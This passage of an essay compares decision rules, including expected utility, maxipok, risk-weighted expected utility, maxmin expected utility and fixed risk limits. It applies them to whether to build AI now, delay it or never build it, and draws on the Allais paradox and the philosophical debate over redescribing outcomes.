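$$\text{EU}(a) = P(\text{OK}\mid a)\times 1 + P(\text{catastrophe}\mid a)\times 0 = P(\text{OK}\mid a).$$

Maximizing expected utility with these two levels leads to the same choices as maxipok, so an observer who saw only someone's choices couldn't tell whether she follows the rule or values all good futures equally. To find out, we could ask her to compare two futures that involve no danger. She would probably say that safe AI now is better than safe AI in ten years, but that she ignores the difference because survival matters more.

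If she uses that difference to break ties, two levels no longer describe her preferences exactly, though nearly equal levels come close. At a 2% risk from AI, delay raises the chance of survival from 98% to 98.01%. Expected utility then favours delay only if late success is worth at least 99.99% as much as early success.

Maximin is the limit of expected utility as risk aversion grows. In an appendix on years of life, Bostrom gives a standard formula that we can apply to the points in the worked example:

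$$u(v) = \frac{1-e^{-\kappa v}}{\kappa}$$

Here *v* is the value of an outcome, and a higher *κ* means that additional value counts for less. Suppose background risk doesn't count, so never building AI guarantees a value of 60. When *κ* is close to zero, the person maximizes expected value and accepts a risk of up to 40% to build AI now. She accepts up to 4.3% at a *κ* of 0.05, 0.24% at 0.1, and about six in a million at 0.2. As *κ* rises, the risk she accepts approaches zero, the most that maximin allows, but stays above zero for any finite *κ*.

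If background risk does count, maximin ranks all three options equally, but a very risk-averse person still has a preference. At a *κ* of 0.1, the utilities of surviving with and without AI differ by only about 0.25%, so she chooses mostly by the chance of survival. She switches from building now to delay at 2.0%, and from delay to never building at 8.5%. Maxipok's thresholds are almost the same, at 2.0% and 8.1%, when an OK outcome means survival.

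This rewriting changes what the numbers mean. The very risk-averse person can agree that survival without AI is worth 60 and still choose as she does. Her new utilities combine how good she thinks the futures are with her attitude to risk.

Some economists don't mind, because they use utility only to describe choices. In *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), the philosophers H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley object that anyone who uses decision theory to recommend a policy needs utilities that exist before the choice is made. This objection is especially strong for superintelligence, because there is no record of past launches from which to infer humanity's utilities.

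### What the Allais choices show

Judging by the worked example alone, risk-weighted expected utility also seems easy to rewrite as ordinary expected utility with different values. Each option in the example leads either to survival or to an outcome worth 0, so someone who squares probabilities scores it at *q*²*v*, where *q* is the chance of survival and *v* is its value. Taking square roots keeps the ranking the same and gives *q*√*v*, which is an ordinary expected utility. On a scale from 0 to 100, this raises the value of late success from 95 to 97.5 and that of survival without AI from 60 to 77.5. Someone who maximized expected value with these values would make the same choice at every level of risk.

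Telling the two people apart takes a choice with at least three outcomes. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In Stefánsson and Bradley's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
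| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C, because both are long shots and D pays far more. No utilities for the three prizes can explain both preferences. Let $0 be worth 0, $1 million be worth 1 and $5 million be worth 1 + *k*. Preferring A to B requires

$$1 > 0.89 + 0.10(1+k), \quad\text{so}\quad k < 0.1,$$

while preferring D to C requires

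$$0.10(1+k) > 0.11, \quad\text{so}\quad k > 0.1.$$

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they cancel out under expected utility and the two choices become identical.

Someone who squares probabilities can have both preferences, for any *k* between 0.21 and 1.99. She values raising a 99% chance to certainty more than nine times as much as raising a 10% chance to 11%. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that Allais meant the choices as an argument about how a rational person may choose, not a report of common mistakes.

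The same pattern can arise with extinction. Suppose humanity can keep its present future, worth 60, or start a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone, a 10% chance of producing the best future, worth 100, and an 89% chance of changing nothing. Now suppose that in the 89% of cases where the project would have changed nothing, an asteroid wipes out humanity whatever people do. Expected value favours the project with or without the asteroid. Someone who squares probabilities rejects the project without the asteroid, where it scores 59.2 against 60, but starts it with the asteroid, where it scores 1.0 against 0.7. She accepts the gamble only when survival is already unlikely.

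Maxmin expected utility also can't be rewritten as a change in beliefs or values, although in the worked example it looks like a belief. If *p* could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, someone who follows the rule chooses as if she were sure it was 30%. But suppose we offer her a prize of 10 points if AI would be safe, or the same prize if AI would be fatal. She values the first offer at 7 points and the second at 0.1. No single probability gives both figures, because the two values would then add up to 10. Changing the utility of the prize would not help, since it is the same in both offers. The same difficulty arises with Ellsberg's urns.

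Philosophers also dispute whether risk-weighted expected utility explains the Allais choices. Winning a million dollars is itself a gamble, because the winner's life may still go well or badly. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that the theory has trouble producing the usual preferences once it includes this wider uncertainty, and they reject two replies from Buchak. The values of 60 and 100 in the AI example also stand for many possible futures, so a full calculation would have to apply the risk function to all of them together.

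### Redescribing the outcomes

People who want to keep expected utility can call the Allais preferences irrational or describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than winning nothing in a long shot. Similarly, extinction may be worse if people caused it when they were otherwise safe than if they were probably doomed anyway. Once these count as different outcomes with different utilities, the preferences no longer contradict expected utility.

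Pettigrew offers a general method in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). He attaches utility to an outcome together with the act that produced it. The usual utility of the outcome is multiplied by a factor

$$s = \frac{r(\text{chance of this outcome or better}) - r(\text{chance of something better})}{\text{chance of exactly this outcome}}.$$

If *p* is 10% and *r* squares probabilities, the factor for a successful launch is 0.81/0.9, or 0.9. Success is then worth 90 instead of 100, and extinction is still worth 0. The ordinary expected utility of building now is therefore 0.9 × 90, or 81, the same score that squaring the probabilities gave.

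Pettigrew wants this result because he thinks the value of an act should be an estimate of the value of its outcome. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, illustrates Pettigrew's argument with two bets, one paying 100 on heads and the other 100 on tails. Someone who maximizes expected utility values each bet at 50, while someone who squares probabilities values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. But the argument depends on squaring the errors, since the plain errors add up to 100 for both. Buchak also points out that someone with worse estimates does not necessarily pick an act that is worse in every state.

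Buchak earlier objected that redescription leaves too much freedom in choosing utilities. If every outcome belongs to only one act, we can choose utilities to fit any preferences, so one choice gives no evidence about the next. Pettigrew avoids this by deriving the new utilities from a single risk function. Buchak accepts that his method is consistent, but argues that the resulting numbers don't measure anything recognizable.

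In the worked example, adding 100 to every value should make no difference, because the zero point is arbitrary. But for someone who squares probabilities, building now at a 10% risk then gives success a utility of 180 (200 × 0.9) and extinction a utility of 190 (100 × 1.9). Extinction ends up with the higher utility although the person's choices haven't changed, so the method fails if these utilities are supposed to show which outcome she prefers.

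Buchak also thinks decision theory should keep ends separate from the means of reaching them. Pettigrew answers that people reasonably care how an outcome comes about. He cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's point that someone may consider a killing worse if she commits it than if another person does. A government could likewise think it worse to cause extinction by launching AI than to suffer it from an asteroid. That is a good reason to distinguish some outcomes by their causes, but a weaker reason to multiply the utility of every prize by a factor that depends on its odds.

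Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, are more sceptical. They tried to redescribe the Allais choices using existing theories of regret and disappointment, and found that these either keep the axioms of expected utility or reproduce the Allais preferences, but never both. Redescription works better for Ellsberg's choices, partly because there it also revises the list of states.

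The philosopher Schwarz considers the dispute largely verbal in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. Economists often define utility over money or goods, and philosophers often define it over everything a person cares about, including safety and regret. Any behaviour can fit expected utility under the philosophers' definition, and Schwarz doesn't object to that. But the claim that people differ only in their values is then true by definition, so it can't be used to work out what two people who disagree about AI should discuss.

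As a compromise, Stefánsson and Bradley treat attitudes to risk as desires about how chances are spread. In their example, Ann and Bob have the same beliefs and value money in the same way, but Ann will pay $5 for a 50% chance of $10 and Bob will pay only $3. Bob wants his prospects to be more even. We can call this desire a value and still distinguish it from his view of how good each outcome is.

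### Two disagreements about AI

Bostrom's early argument for reducing existential risk and his 2026 paper both use expected value. In the early argument, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of more than ten million years, because nearly everyone who matters has yet to be born. In the 2026 paper, the same cut gives each living person about 14 more years of expected life, because a successful launch would give them 1,400 years. At a 10% risk, each year of waiting reduces their expected life by about 30 years, so the cut justifies a delay of less than six months.

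The choice of whom to count is a difference of values. Bostrom's early argument already allowed that someone who counts only existing people would have to balance speed against safety, so this difference isn't evidence that he changed his mind. Beliefs matter too, because the figure of ten million years depends on a forecast that humanity could last for about a billion years.

Jones's results are harder to classify. His break-even risk for 10% growth falls from 35% to 4.9% when the coefficient of relative risk aversion rises from just above 1 to 2. On one reading, the coefficient describes how much extra consumption improves a life. At a coefficient of 2, even infinite wealth would make the average American only a sixth better off than today. If so, people who disagree about the coefficient disagree about how much money improves lives, and they could look for evidence in how rich and poor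 people live.

On the other reading, the coefficient measures unwillingness to gamble. Someone might think that great wealth would improve life enormously and still refuse to risk extinction for it. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, describes Jones's utility curve as representing "aversion to risk".

Stefánsson and Bradley illustrate the difference with a story from the philosopher Bengt Hansson. A professional gambler won't exchange his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. An analyst calls him risk-averse, but he replies that he just has no use for a second copy. Another person might want all three copies but refuse the same exchange because they dislike gambling.

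The two readings give different answers when AI lengthens lives. If the coefficient means only that extra consumption is worth little, it gives no reason for caution about gambling for extra years. On Jones's discount rates, halving the death rate is then enough by itself to justify a 25% risk of extinction. If the coefficient reflects a general reluctance to gamble, that reluctance should apply to years of life too. Someone who applied it by squaring the chance of survival would accept a risk of only about 13%. Jones's model fits the first reading better, despite the coefficient's name, because the planner's caution about consumption doesn't carry over to lifespans.

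Bostrom's curve for longer lives has the same ambiguity, and he says it can also be viewed as a form of risk aversion. A person who refuses to risk her life for a chance to double its length may think later years matter less, or she may not want to take the risk.

### Questions that separate the sources

Buchak argues that we can use a person's preferences to distinguish her beliefs, utilities and attitude to risk. We can learn her beliefs from which of two events she would rather bet on, her utilities from which improvements she would trade for each other, and her attitude to risk from how much compensation she wants elsewhere in a gamble when its best outcome gets worse. We can use a similar approach to find out why people disagree about AI.

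The first step is to fix the probabilities. If two people agree once they both suppose that *p* is exactly 10%, their disagreement came from their estimates or from how they handle an uncertain estimate. The next step is to have them compare outcomes that involve no risk, such as a century with safe AI and 167 years without it. Someone who considers these equally good, and thinks the value of a life simply adds up over time, agrees with the example's ratio of 100 to 60. Someone who thinks 110 years without AI would be enough to match the century with it values life without AI much more highly.

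Then vary the odds, the benefits and the width of the range. Suppose people can choose only between building now and a ten-year delay:

| Question | Expected value | Expected value, if late success is worth 97.5 | Squared probabilities | Maxmin expected utility | 7% risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* is exactly 10% | Build now | Delay | Delay | Build now | Delay |
| The best guess is 10%, but *p* could be 1% to 30% | Build now | Delay | Delay | Delay | Delay |
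| *p* is exactly 10%, and early success is worth 200 | Build now | Build now | Build now | Build now | Delay |

Only the person with a fixed limit refuses the larger benefit, and only the one who uses maxmin expected utility changes her mind when the range widens. The second and third columns match, so the answers to these questions can't show whether someone places a higher value on late success or squares probabilities. The example with the project and the asteroid can, because someone who rejects the project in the safe world and starts it in the doomed one isn't maximizing expected value over those three outcomes.

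Repeating the choice is another test, because repetition makes attitudes to risk matter less, as in Buchak's coin flips. If a government were choosing for 1,000 distant planets, each with an independent 10% risk from AI, building now would almost certainly save about 900 of them. Someone who squares probabilities would therefore build on all of them, although she would choose delay for a single planet. If she still chose delay for all 1,000, her reason would be something other than her attitude to risk, perhaps a belief that nobody may impose such a risk on a planet's people.

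Asking several such questions is more informative than asking whether a 10% risk is acceptable, since a refusal could come from any of these sources.

### When someone is unsure which rule is right

A person may understand every rule and still not know which one to follow. MacAskill has studied this problem in another dispute in decision theory, over whether to judge an act only by its effects or also by what it indicates about the world. He proposes that people should treat uncertainty about the theories like other uncertainty, weighing each theory's recommendation by their confidence in the theory and by how much is at stake according to it.

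Suppose the best guess for *p* is 10%, the range is 1% to 30%, and she is 60% confident in expected value and 40% in maxmin expected utility. Expected value favours building now by 0.65 points, while maxmin expected utility favours delay by 9.9. Weighted by her confidence in each rule, the totals are about 0.4 for building now and 4.0 for delay, so she should wait. She would need to be about 94% confident in expected value before building now had the higher total.

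That calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a point means the same under both rules. Someone who squares probabilities gives delay a score of 84.0 and building now 81, a gap of 3.0. Taking the square root of each score and multiplying by ten keeps her ranking and still gives a scale from 0 for certain extinction to 100 for the certain best outcome, but the gap shrinks to 1.7. For a person who is 75% confident in expected value and 25% in squared probabilities, the original scores favour delay and the restated ones favour building now, and neither rule determines which scores to use.

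Fixed limits are even harder to include, because they only permit or forbid actions. If breaking a limit counts as infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-million confidence that the limit is correct outweighs everything else. If breaking it counts as finitely bad, a large enough benefit can justify doing so, which means the limit is no longer fixed.

Weighing rules by confidence and stakes also leads to a regress, because it is itself a kind of expected value calculation, and a person who doubts expected value has reason to doubt it here too. She could apply minimax regret to the rules instead, but then she would need a reason to prefer that method, and so on. In practice she has to stop somewhere, but where she stops doesn't matter when the methods agree. In the example with 60% and 40% confidence, minimax regret also favors delay, because delay loses at most 0.65 points by either rule's standard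 and building now could lose 9.9.

This suggests looking for options that do well under many rules, without settling which rule is correct. Counting the rules that favor an option is a poor way to do this, because someone could tip the result by adding several similar rules. A better test is how badly an option does under the rules that reject it. Agreement between rules also can't correct a mistaken assumption that they share. Squared probabilities, maxmin expected utility and minimax regret all favor delay if ten years of research would remove half the danger, but all three favor building now if it would remove only a tenth.
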